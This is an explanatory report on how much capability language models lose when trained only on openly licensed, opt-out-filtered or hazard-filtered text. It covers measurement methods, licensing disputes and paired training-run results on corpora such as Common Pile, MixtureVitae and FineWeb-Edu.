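# How much capability is lost by training only on licensed or filtered data

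## What data restrictions are and how their cost is measured

A large language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from text that its developer has gathered, largely from the public web. A data restriction is a rule that keeps some of that text out of training because of its licence, its owner's wishes or its content. Developers adopt these rules to avoid copyright disputes, to respect website owners who don't want their text used for AI training, to make a model less abusive, or to keep it from learning about dangerous subjects. Any such rule leaves the model with less text to learn from, which may weaken abilities the developer meant to keep.

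Such a loss is one form of what AI safety researchers call the alignment tax, which is the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safer or better behaved. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, states the worry behind the term: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

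### Pretraining, loss and benchmarks

Pretraining is the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a general-purpose model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In this stage, a language model processes a vast collection of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Later stages refine the model for use, but data restrictions mainly affect pretraining.

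Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

Researchers score the predictions with a quantity called the loss. They take a text that the model has not seen, note the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

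loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token).

A lower loss is better. A model that guessed at random among the roughly 50,000 tokens of a typical vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8, the figure *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives for random performance. The paper's best model trained on a 670-million-token sample of raw web text reached 3.37, equivalent to guessing at random among 29 tokens.

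A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so random guessing earns a score called the chance level, which is 25% when each question has four choices.

### How developers pick out the text

A developer who trains only on openly licensed text uses works that are in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. Developers mostly select this text by source, such as old books, government documents, encyclopedias and program code with a permissive licence. They exclude web pages by default because most carry no such licence.

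Developers who honour opt-outs include data by default and leave it out only if its owner has objected. Owners usually object through robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the crawlers (automated visitors) it does not want and the pages they should not visit. One line can exclude a whole site, regardless of the quality of its pages.

Toxicity filters use wording to identify toxic text, commonly defined as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), lists the usual tools as hand-written rules and simple classifiers that score short runs of words.

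Hazardous knowledge is harder to find, because a dangerous paper on virology shares most of its vocabulary with a harmless one. O'Brien's team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and were kept without further checks. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small model trained on documents labelled by experts or another language model. It estimated the probability that a document belonged to the target domain, the knowledge the filter is supposed to remove. The whole procedure used less than 1% as much compute as training. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had found, 8.42% of the pretraining set.

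### Where the harm comes from

The plainest effect of any restriction is that fewer distinct tokens remain. Scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's size and data to its performance, give an idea of what that does. Wang and colleagues reproduce the best-known one, the Chinchilla law, with its fitted constants:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, with no text repeated. Going from 100 billion tokens to 90 billion raises the last term from about 0.342 to 0.352, so the loss goes up by 0.01. This assumes that the missing tenth was neither better nor worse than the rest.

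A developer can partly make up for lost data by training on the remaining text more than once. The survey cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as training on new data, with diminishing returns after that. Severe filters can leave so little text that a developer would need more than four passes. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered web corpus, keeps about 1% of the original crawl. That still leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens, but Mohri and colleagues note that, even with repetition, this is less than the amount needed under the Chinchilla law for a trillion-parameter model.

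Token counts are a poor guide to lost capability when the removed text is all of one kind. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. Those articles made up only 3.7% of the tokens, but the model trained without them also did worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment. These subjects are the adjacent domain, meaning the harmless knowledge closest to what the filter removes. Filters can also remove styles of writing. The survey by Wang's team cites two 2021 studies in which toxicity filters marginalised dialects and text that mentions minority identities.

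Filters also make mistakes. A classifier's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it flags that are unwanted. Shilov and colleagues put the hazardous-biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* at 98% recall and 44% precision, so it misses 2 of every 100 hazardous documents, and 56 of every 100 documents it removes are harmless. The developer can shift the balance by moving the cut-off, but for a classifier of a given quality, higher recall means losing more good text. Adding a second check can reduce the loss. In a shorter final phase of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues removed 9.36% of documents with the word search alone and 4.96% when the classifier then checked the documents the search had flagged.

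Even a perfect document classifier would remove some harmless text, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore tried removing individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

### Why a restriction can also help

Much of the web is spam, menus and broken text, and developers routinely filter for quality before they consider licences or hazards. Quality filtering shows that removing text can improve a model, though this report does not count it as a data restriction. Removing low-value text frees compute for training on better text. Wang and colleagues report that quality filtering usually raises performance, with an exception from 2021 in which an aggressive filter lowered it on a wide range of tasks.

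How much filtering helps depends on the amount of training compute. Mohri's team found that filtered versions of their web sample produced better models when compute was low, and that the raw sample did better when compute was high, provided the model was big enough. A model trained with little compute sees only a fraction of the available text, so it helps to choose the best. With a lot of compute, the best text runs out and the model repeats it many times, while the discarded text would at least have been new. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already described this reversal in models trained on image-caption pairs. For language models, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that on one web corpus the best share of text to keep grew as compute to the power 0.14, so ten times the compute called for keeping about 1.4 times as much text.

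The "unrestricted" model in a study of data restrictions has rarely been trained on the raw web. *Deep Ignorance* started from a deduplicated version of DCLM, and Rathi and Radford started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection chosen for its educational value. Both therefore measure the capability lost by removing text from an already cleaned corpus, where each deleted document is probably more useful for training than a random web page.

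### What takes the place of the removed text

If a developer has 100 billion tokens and a filter removes 10 billion, the developer can train on the remaining 90 billion. The restricted model then gets 10% less training as well as different data, so it will probably perform worse even if the deleted text had no special value. Alternatively, the developer can keep the token count at 100 billion by repeating some of the remaining text or adding other text. Training compute is then equal, and any difference in performance comes from the training data. The restricted model may even perform better if the replacement text is better than the text that was removed.

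Shilov's team used both rules in one paper. In an experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, they removed the Spanish and made one pass over the remaining text. In the Wikipedia experiment, they removed biology but kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model trained on more of everything else. It outperformed the unfiltered model on history, geography and culture by an amount equivalent to about 10% of the training compute, but did worse on subjects close to biology. Most of that gain in general knowledge would not be expected under the smaller-corpus rule.

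O'Brien's team also held the token count fixed, at 550 billion, by training the filtered models for slightly more than one pass. In the version that used the classifier in the final phase, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the word search had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly the same. This favors the filter, but it is realistic for any developer who can find such documents. Mohri's team instead trained on each version of the data with whatever model size and number of passes worked best, within the limits of their computers, and compared the lowest losses.

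None of these rules suits every purpose. A developer with more text than it can process will replace whatever a restriction removes, so a fixed token count fits its situation well. For a developer that has already used nearly all the available text, or that can use only openly licensed text, the shortage contributes to the loss of capability, and a study that ignores it will underestimate that loss.

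### Three measures of cost

The capability cost of a data restriction is how much worse the restricted model does than a matched unrestricted model on abilities the restriction was not meant to remove. Researchers express it in benchmark points, loss or compute.

Benchmark points are the most familiar, but they need a correction for guessing. On a four-choice test, let the unrestricted model score 45% and the restricted one 40%. The restricted model seems to have kept 89% of the performance. Much of both scores is luck, however, and the share that survives above the chance level is

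(restricted score − chance) / (unrestricted score − chance) = (40 − 25) / (45 − 25) = 75%.

The formula is unreliable when both models are weak. Scores of 28% and 27% differ by only one point but give a ratio of two thirds. Small models are often that weak. Rathi and Radford got no useful signal from their medical benchmarks until their models reached 1.8 billion parameters.

Loss avoids this problem because it falls as a model improves, long before the model can answer exam questions. Mohri and colleagues prefer it because it tracks performance on practical tasks and moves more smoothly than question-answering scores. But the result depends on the test text. A model trained without internet forums will predict forum posts badly even if it has lost no ability that users would miss. The units are also hard to interpret. Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering the loss from 10 to 9 takes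 far less compute and data than lowering it from 3 to 2.

Researchers therefore measure the compute-equivalent cost, which is the share of an unrestricted model's training compute that could be cut with the model still matching the restricted one. They train several unrestricted models of different sizes, plot their loss against compute, and find the compute at which the curve reaches the restricted model's loss. Shilov's team fitted the curve loss = α × C^(−β), where C is compute, to four models with between 34 and 254 million parameters. Rathi and Radford interpolated between their unrestricted models.

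An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the full training budget be C = 1 and let unrestricted models follow

loss = 3 × C^(−0.1).

At full budget the unrestricted model has a loss of 3.00. The restricted model, with the same budget, has 3.06. An unrestricted model would have that loss at

C = (3.00 / 3.06)^10 ≈ 0.82,

so it could give up 18% of its compute, and the compute-equivalent cost is 18%. A difference of 2% in loss has turned into almost a fifth of the training budget. Had the restricted model reached 2.97 instead, C would be about 1.11 and the cost would be minus 11%, a gain.

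The accuracy of the answer depends on the curve. Each kind of test text needs its own curve (Shilov's team fitted separate ones for biology, related subjects and general knowledge), and a curve fitted to small models may not hold for large ones. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses a related measure, the extra compute that a safer model needs when it is in use, after training, to match the performance of the less safe one. That percentage is not interchangeable with the one read from the curve.

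### Noise between runs

Two models trained on the same data will not get exactly the same scores, because training starts from random parameter values and takes the text in a random order. Scores also depend on when training stops. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested one-billion-parameter models at the last 30 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of training. Scores on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points, although the data and method stayed the same. They also trained twenty more models, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these runs.

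A one-point difference between a single restricted run and a single unrestricted run may therefore be noise, but it may also reflect a real loss. If ten times the compute adds ten points on some benchmark (round numbers again), one point corresponds to about a fifth of the training compute, and a restriction could waste that much without a detectable change in the scores. *Deep Ignorance* reports no observed degradation in unrelated abilities, which is good evidence against a large loss but much weaker evidence against a small one.

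Averaging more runs is the obvious way to reduce noise, but few teams can afford many at this price. Shilov's team averaged three runs for each method on Wikipedia, using models a small fraction of the size of O'Brien's. As cheaper alternatives, Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of several late checkpoints, dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark, and, where possible, using a loss-based metric instead of the percentage of correct answers. They also found that a benchmark better predicted how large models would rank when the spread between small models' scores was wide relative to the noise, and that neither a wide spread nor low noise was enough alone.

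## Paired training runs on openly licensed text

Paired training runs, in which models are trained identically except for the data, are the most direct way to measure what a model loses by learning only from openly licensed text. Two research groups have published such comparisons, both with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. In each, models trained on the best web corpus scored higher on average than those trained on any openly licensed corpus. The size of the gap depends on which texts the collectors counted as open, and they disagree about that.

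### What counts as openly licensed

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) accepts any licence that meets the usual standard, the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition 2.1. Creative Commons licences qualify if they require only credit (CC BY), or credit and the same licence on adapted versions (CC BY-SA, or share-alike). Permissive software licences such as MIT also qualify, but licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not. Public-domain works count too, whether their copyright has expired, their owners have given it up, or the law never granted any, as with documents written by the US federal government.

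The disagreement over share-alike licences matters most, because Wikipedia uses one, CC BY-SA. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, how a model developer could comply. The foundation answered that a general notice to customers would not be enough, and that the notice had to reach everyone with whom the developer shared the content. Crediting the articles behind a given model output is difficult and expensive, if it is possible at all, so the KL3M team left Wikipedia out, though they concede that the foundation's reading is not definitive. Kandpal's team kept Wikipedia in. Together with its sister sites and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which uses the same licence, it supplies 22% of the tokens in their training mix.

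Licence labels are also often wrong. Someone may repost a copyrighted work under a free licence that they have no right to grant, a practice known as licence laundering. Kandpal's team accepted only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They rejected OpenAlex, a large catalogue of scholarly papers, because its licence data is unreliable. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to choose most of its scientific papers. Bommarito and colleagues write that even a cursory look at Common Corpus turns up a significant quantity of restricted material. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) started from the German part of Common Corpus, and its stricter checks, together with quality rules, cut 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. Even a correct label can mislead when it belongs to a collection. The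 open licence on FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, covers the compilation but not the individual pages, whose authors keep their copyright.

The collectors also disagree about text written by language models. Kandpal's team avoids it because it is unsettled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can be openly licensed. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) admits such text if the model that wrote it has a permissive licence and the source material was permissively licensed or in the public domain. Labels can be wrong here too. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, gives the example of a Tamil translation of Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers. The translation carries the open GPL-3.0 licence, although the original's licence forbids commercial use. The report also mentions a text-recognition model whose licence treats any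 model trained substantially on its output as a derivative.

### The corpora

| Corpus | Size | Make-up | Contested choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | 228 billion tokens | Legal, scientific and news text, books, conversations and code from 12 sources, in English | Includes discussions from Hacker News, which has no open licence |
| KL3M | 580 billion tokens in its ready-made snapshot | Almost entirely government documents | Excludes share-alike text |
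| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Old books and newspapers, government records, papers, web text and code, in many languages | Relies on OpenAlex for licence data |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes, or about 1.9 trillion tokens | Code, patents, papers, forums, wikis, books and video transcripts from 30 sources, mainly in English | Includes share-alike text |
| MixtureVitae | 211 billion tokens | Web pages, encyclopedias, papers, code, mathematics and instruction data | Includes model-written text and some government websites without an open licence |

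The sizes overstate how much good training text there is. Kandpal's team cleaned the Common Pile down to 1.8 terabytes before using it, or about 460 billion tokens at the four bytes per token in their tables. Most of what they removed was code, of which they kept only the educational and well-documented part. Patents were the largest remaining source, but the team limited them to 4% of the final training mix because they are repetitive and unlike ordinary prose. Scientific papers from one collection made up 27%.

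Ordinary web pages are rare in these corpora. Kandpal's team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public archive behind most web corpora, for pages with an open Creative Commons mark. Many pages carry the mark only for a single image, so the team checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. After cleaning, this left 58 gigabytes, or about 15 billion tokens. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped.

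Clear licences are scarcer still among images. In *AI needs better data than the law allows*, Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025) audited LAION-5B, one of the largest public image datasets, and found that fewer than 0.01% of its images were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. They also found that filtering by licence made the remaining images much less representative, and that letting creators opt out caused less distortion than requiring their permission in advance. The audit counted clear labels in a web scrape, so many usable images could still exist. CommonCanvas, a dataset built from Creative Commons images, has about 70 million.

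### The Common Pile comparison

Kandpal's team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several corpora, using 28 billion tokens from each and following a procedure that FineWeb's creators had used to compare web data. Each run took about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly an eightieth of the compute used for a *Deep Ignorance* model. Four of the corpora were openly licensed, including the cleaned Common Pile. The team compared these with FineWeb (which reflects current filtering practice), OSCAR (a relatively lightly filtered web corpus) and the Pile (an older collection of 22 varied sources). The scores are percentages.

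| Training data | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | SocialIQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 29.1 | 38.0 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 34.2 | 40.3 | 42.4 |
| OSCAR | 27.6 | 35.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Common Pile (cleaned) | 29.5 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 32.4 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 27.8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 28.6 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
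| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 37.7 | 35.7 |
| Open License Corpus | 27.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 27.4 | 38.5 | 35.3 |
| KL3M | 26.3 | 31.8 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 34.2 |

The last column is the mean of the seven scores shown. The paper's averages are one to two points higher, but the order of the models is the same.

The model trained on the Common Pile outscored those trained on the other open corpora on all seven benchmarks. Some of that lead may come from tuning. Kandpal's team chose the proportions of the Common Pile's sources after training a separate model on each large source and scoring it on the same benchmarks, and the paper describes no such adjustment for the other open corpora. Common Corpus was also at a disadvantage because all the benchmarks are in English and much of its text is not.

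The model trained on the Common Pile scored 3.2 points lower on average than the one trained on FineWeb, but it did not trail on the two tests closest to school and university knowledge. The models tied on ARC (science questions), and the Common Pile model led by 0.4 points on MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects). Kandpal and colleagues describe their model as the best on both, but a 0.4-point lead is too small to be meaningful, given the noise that Heineman's team found between checkpoints of a single run. Both models scored only about four points above chance on MMLU.

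The losses were on tests of everyday common sense. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description of an ordinary activity. PIQA covers how to do practical tasks, and CommonsenseQA covers familiar objects and situations. After correction for guessing, the Common Pile model's score was 64% of the FineWeb model's on HellaSwag, 68% on PIQA and 71% on CommonsenseQA.

Kandpal's team attributes this to the kinds of text that are missing. A shortage of text cannot explain it, since each corpus holds several times the 28 billion tokens that the runs used. The team cites a 2025 finding that HellaSwag scores depend most on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, all of which are rare in the Common Pile. Papers, patents and court decisions seldom describe everyday tasks such as icing a cake or changing a tyre. The team did not test the explanation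 by adding such pages, but one of their other runs fits it. Removing a collection of task examples that supplied only about 0.5% of the training mix lowered the HellaSwag score by 2.3 points and the mean by 0.7, so a small amount of the right text can evidently make a large difference on this benchmark.

The estimated loss depends heavily on which web corpus is used for comparison. The Common Pile model was only 0.2 points behind the OSCAR model, so on these tests carefully mixed open text was about as useful as lightly filtered web text. But a developer free to use the web would filter it well, so FineWeb is the better comparison for estimating the loss. The choice of benchmarks makes the loss look larger, because at least 13% of the Common Pile mix was program code and none of the seven tests measures coding. When the same team later trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the mix, code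 was one of their strengths.

### The open-sci-ref comparison

In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, with more than ten times as much compute for each of the biggest models. They trained models of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora, with the same architecture, tokenizer and training settings. Six corpora had mixed or unspecified licences. The other three were the English part of Common Corpus, the Common Pile mix, and MixtureVitae.

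The web-based corpora ranked in much the same order at every model size. Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM were strongest, followed by FineWeb-Edu and HPLT-2.0, then the Pile and SlimPajama. Common Corpus was weakest across the sizes, even with its non-English text removed. The Common Pile was better but did not match the well-filtered web corpora. MixtureVitae rose in the ranking as models grew, from near the bottom at 0.13 billion parameters to level with FineWeb-Edu and HPLT-2.0 at 1.7 billion, so tests on only the smallest models would have greatly underestimated it.

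The researchers scored the models on eleven benchmarks. The table gives the fraction of questions that the 1.7-billion-parameter models answered correctly after training on 300 billion tokens.

| Training data | All eleven | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| MixtureVitae | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Common Pile mix | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
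| Common Corpus (English) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

The MixtureVitae model nearly matches the FineWeb-Edu model on the overall average only because of two tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where the FineWeb-Edu model did hardly better than guessing (chance is 0.25 and 0.20, respectively). The MixtureVitae model trailed on eight of the other nine, including HellaSwag by 0.55 to 0.67 and PIQA by 0.71 to 0.77, and a deficit this consistent is unlikely to be noise. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

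The deficit is also fairly large. Nezhurina's team trained another FineWeb-Edu model on a trillion tokens, and it averaged 0.67 on the same nine tests. More than tripling the training compute raised the average by 0.03, which is less than MixtureVitae's deficit of 0.05. That deficit doesn't convert neatly into an amount of compute, because scores usually rise faster at smaller training budgets.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their corpus, MixtureVitae, more favourably, writing that models trained on it surpass those trained on FineWeb-Edu at this scale. Their average omits CommonsenseQA, one of the eleven tests. On the other ten, the scores in *open-sci-ref-0.02* average 0.57 for MixtureVitae and 0.60 for FineWeb-Edu. The two papers share several authors, and the later one makes more cautious claims. Other alternatives are stronger than FineWeb-Edu, which averaged 0.60 on all eleven tests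 at a trillion tokens, against 0.64 for DCLM and 0.67 for Nemotron-CC-HQ.

### What the instruction data contributes

MixtureVitae contains a lot of instruction data, meaning questions or requests paired with suitable answers, often with the reasoning written out. Developers normally save most such data for after pretraining, but Nguyen's team included it in pretraining and converted part of one large collection into multiple-choice form. A model trained this way has had much more practice at taking tests than one trained on web pages.

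Several results suggest that including instruction-like text in the training data accounts for much of the lead on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. In the runs by Kandpal's team, the Common Pile model scored 29.6% on CommonsenseQA after 28 billion tokens. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, a model of about the same size trained on the same mix scored 21% after 300 billion. The two groups administered the test differently, and the lower score more likely reflects trouble with the format than a loss of common sense from longer training. Nemotron-CC-HQ, which also includes instruction-like text but is not restricted by licence, was the only other corpus whose model scored well on MMLU after 300 billion tokens.

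Nguyen's team also trained models on 100 billion tokens, leaving out parts of the corpus. Removing the instruction and mathematics data lowered the average over ten general benchmarks more than removing the web text did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the instruction and mathematics data reduced the score from 0.47 to 0.03, while removing the web text reduced it to 0.41. The full model trained on 300 billion tokens scored 0.53 on GSM8K, compared with 0.06 for the Common Pile mix and 0.02 or 0.03 for the web corpora.

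Leaked test questions do not seem to explain these mathematics scores. When the team dropped every test problem that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, the GSM8K score was 0.54. However, the corpus includes the official GSM8K practice problems and several large sets of worked mathematics, while the comparison models were not trained on this kind of material. A developer training on web text could add the same material. Training on FineWeb-Edu plus MixtureVitae's instruction data would isolate the effect of licensing, but neither paper reports such a run.

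The instruction data also complicates the claim that MixtureVitae is openly licensed. Nguyen's rule covers the licence of the model that wrote a text and the material it started from, but not the model's own training data. A model can be released under a permissive licence even if it was pretrained on unlicensed web pages. If the writing model was, some of the ability it gained from those pages passes into MixtureVitae through its answers. The good results would then show that a developer can avoid training on unlicensed text if someone else has already done so, but not that nobody needs such text. Kandpal's exclusion of model-written text gives a cleaner measurement of the effect of doing without unlicensed text.

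Other parts of the corpus are also legally uncertain. About 11 billion tokens come from government websites outside the US federal government, for which Nguyen's team relies on fair use and on European exceptions for text and data mining. Another 26.6 billion tokens are code from The Stack v1, whose creators checked the licence of each repository but could not guarantee that of every file. The team also included web pages that mention a permissive licence and contain no phrase such as "all rights reserved". Kandpal's team considered a similar search too error-prone to use without checking domains by hand. Nguyen and colleagues call their approach "permissive-first" and "risk-mitigated", and acknowledge that legal risk remains.

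Nezhurina's team concludes that "licensing status alone is not predictive of performance", and that the mixture, the filtering, the scale and the choice of tests matter too. The first part is well supported, since the three permissive corpora range from 0.47 to 0.56 on the same average. But it does not follow that a licence restriction doesn't reduce capability. A developer without the restriction can use everything in MixtureVitae and the rest of the web, so it should be able to do at least as well with a good mixture. The capability lost is the difference between the best permitted mixture and the best possible one, but these runs compare corpora that various teams happened to have built.

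### Fine-tuning on permissively licensed articles

Licence rules can also apply to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base to read reports of medical trials and judge whether a treatment had significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. Li trained one version on all 2,657 training articles and another on only the 1,431 that were in the public domain or under the CC BY or CC0 licences, a rule that excludes share-alike text.

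Across three runs of each version with the same settings, the unrestricted version answered 94.1% of 1,218 test questions correctly. The restricted version's accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower (95% interval 0.3 to 2.1), so it made about a fifth more errors.

A shortage of data is a likely cause here. All the articles are of the same kind, and the licence rule cut the number of training questions from 10,046 to 5,279. Li reports no run on a random half of the full set, which would have shown whether the licence rule had an effect beyond reducing the amount of data. The result also covers only the last stage of training. Qwen3 has a permissive licence, but its pretraining text is unpublished, so both versions started with whatever the base model had learned from that text.

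## Honouring opt-outs: paired training runs and counts of who opts out

A developer that honours opt-outs loses much less text than one that uses only openly licensed works. In one research group's paired training runs, models did about equally well on general tests with and without the opted-out text, though the runs were too noisy to reveal a small loss. Restoring opted-out medical pages improved medical knowledge in one experiment. These results reflect the opt-outs in force in January 2025, and later counts suggest that a few companies that build or host websites could change the number of opt-outs within weeks.

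### How an opt-out works

To keep a site out of OpenAI's training data, its owner adds a rule to robots.txt that bars GPTBot, OpenAI's training-data crawler, from the path "/", meaning the whole site. An asterisk in place of the name applies the rule to all crawlers, including those of search engines, so owners who want to stay in search results have to list the AI crawlers one by one. Many of these lists are incomplete. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited the sites behind three large web corpora for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Among the biggest sources of one corpus, C4, sites with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 13.3% of the tokens blocked Anthropic's and sites with 4.1% blocked Meta's.

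Some robots.txt files don't do what their owners intended. For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues collected 582,281 of these files in April 2024 and found 42,930 that named a crawler linked to language models. In 74 of those, including weather.com's, the owner had typed an asterisk instead of a slash, which common software treats as permission to visit everything. Another 1,583 sites, among them the scientific publisher Elsevier's, blocked OpenAI's GPTBot completely but gave full access to CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Any developer that uses Common Crawl's public archive, including OpenAI, may still train on those sites' pages.

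The original format also cannot allow one use and forbid another. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, cites a count in which more than a third of classified crawler requests came from crawlers with several purposes. Blocking one of these to prevent training may also remove a site from search, so some owners who object to training probably put up with it. Others state their objection only in their terms of service, which most crawlers ignore. Longpre's team found restrictive terms for 45% to 55% of the tokens in the three corpora, compared with 5% to 7% for robots.txt, so a developer that follows only robots.txt honours a small part of owners' requests.

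Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, although European law requires developers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable opt-outs. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance by changing the file on a busy university website every two weeks. When the file barred most crawlers from the whole site, GPTBot and ClaudeBot (Anthropic's crawler) requested only robots.txt. Only 3% of requests from ByteDance's Bytespider and 4% from Apple's search crawler complied, although Apple promises to respect the file. Average compliance among crawlers that gather AI training data was 77%, weighted by their number of requests. The study identified crawlers by the names they gave, which can be faked. A company whose crawler complies may still get the same pages from an archive or a data vendor.

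### Applying current opt-outs to old crawls

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt at the time of each visit, but a later objection does not remove pages already in the archive. The archive goes back to 2008, and OpenAI announced GPTBot only in August 2023, so most of the archive was collected when hardly anyone had opted out of AI training. A developer who wants to respect owners' current wishes has to check each site's current robots.txt and remove the pages it now disallows, even though Common Crawl was allowed to collect them.

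In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this for FineWeb-Edu. Using robots.txt files from January 2025, they removed pages that blocked any of eleven named AI crawlers or crawlers in general, which cut 8% of the tokens. This rule is stricter than honouring the opt-outs addressed to one company, because it also removes, for example, pages whose owners objected only to ByteDance.

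The comparison is lenient in another respect. Pages whose owners had blocked CCBot before Common Crawl's visit were already missing from FineWeb-Edu, so neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model could learn from them. Fan's team calls the difference in performance between the two models the data compliance gap. Here it measures only what a developer loses by honouring later objections in addition to those earlier ones.

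The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and technology, and health. The overall mix of topics and formats hardly changed, with slightly less news and science and slightly more personal blogs. Blogs are rare in openly licensed corpora, by contrast.

The project page for *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* lists more than 487,000 English-language domains that restrict AI crawlers, so other developers can apply a similar filter. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a complete open model, lists the study as a companion publication.

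### Ten general benchmarks

Fan's team trained three models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters and on 100 billion tokens. One used all of FineWeb-Edu, one used the version without opted-out pages, and the third used that version with news sites removed as well. Each run took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly three times as many as the Common Pile comparison by Kandpal's team. Because all three models processed the same number of tokens, the results don't measure any harm from having less text in total.

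| Benchmark | All text | Opt-outs honoured | Opt-outs honoured, no news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| ARC Easy | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| SocialIQA | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Lambada | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
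| Winogrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Mean of all ten | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Mean without Winogrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

(The paper gives 42.6 as the mean for the run without news, but the ten scores average 42.8.)

Fan and colleagues conclude that the gap in general knowledge is close to zero. The model trained without opted-out text averaged 0.3 points higher, but only because it scored 5.3 points higher on Winogrande. Without Winogrande, it averaged 0.3 points lower. Models taking this test choose which of two nouns fills a blank in a sentence, so guessing gives a score of about 50%, and there is no obvious reason why deleting newspapers and health sites would make a model better at it.

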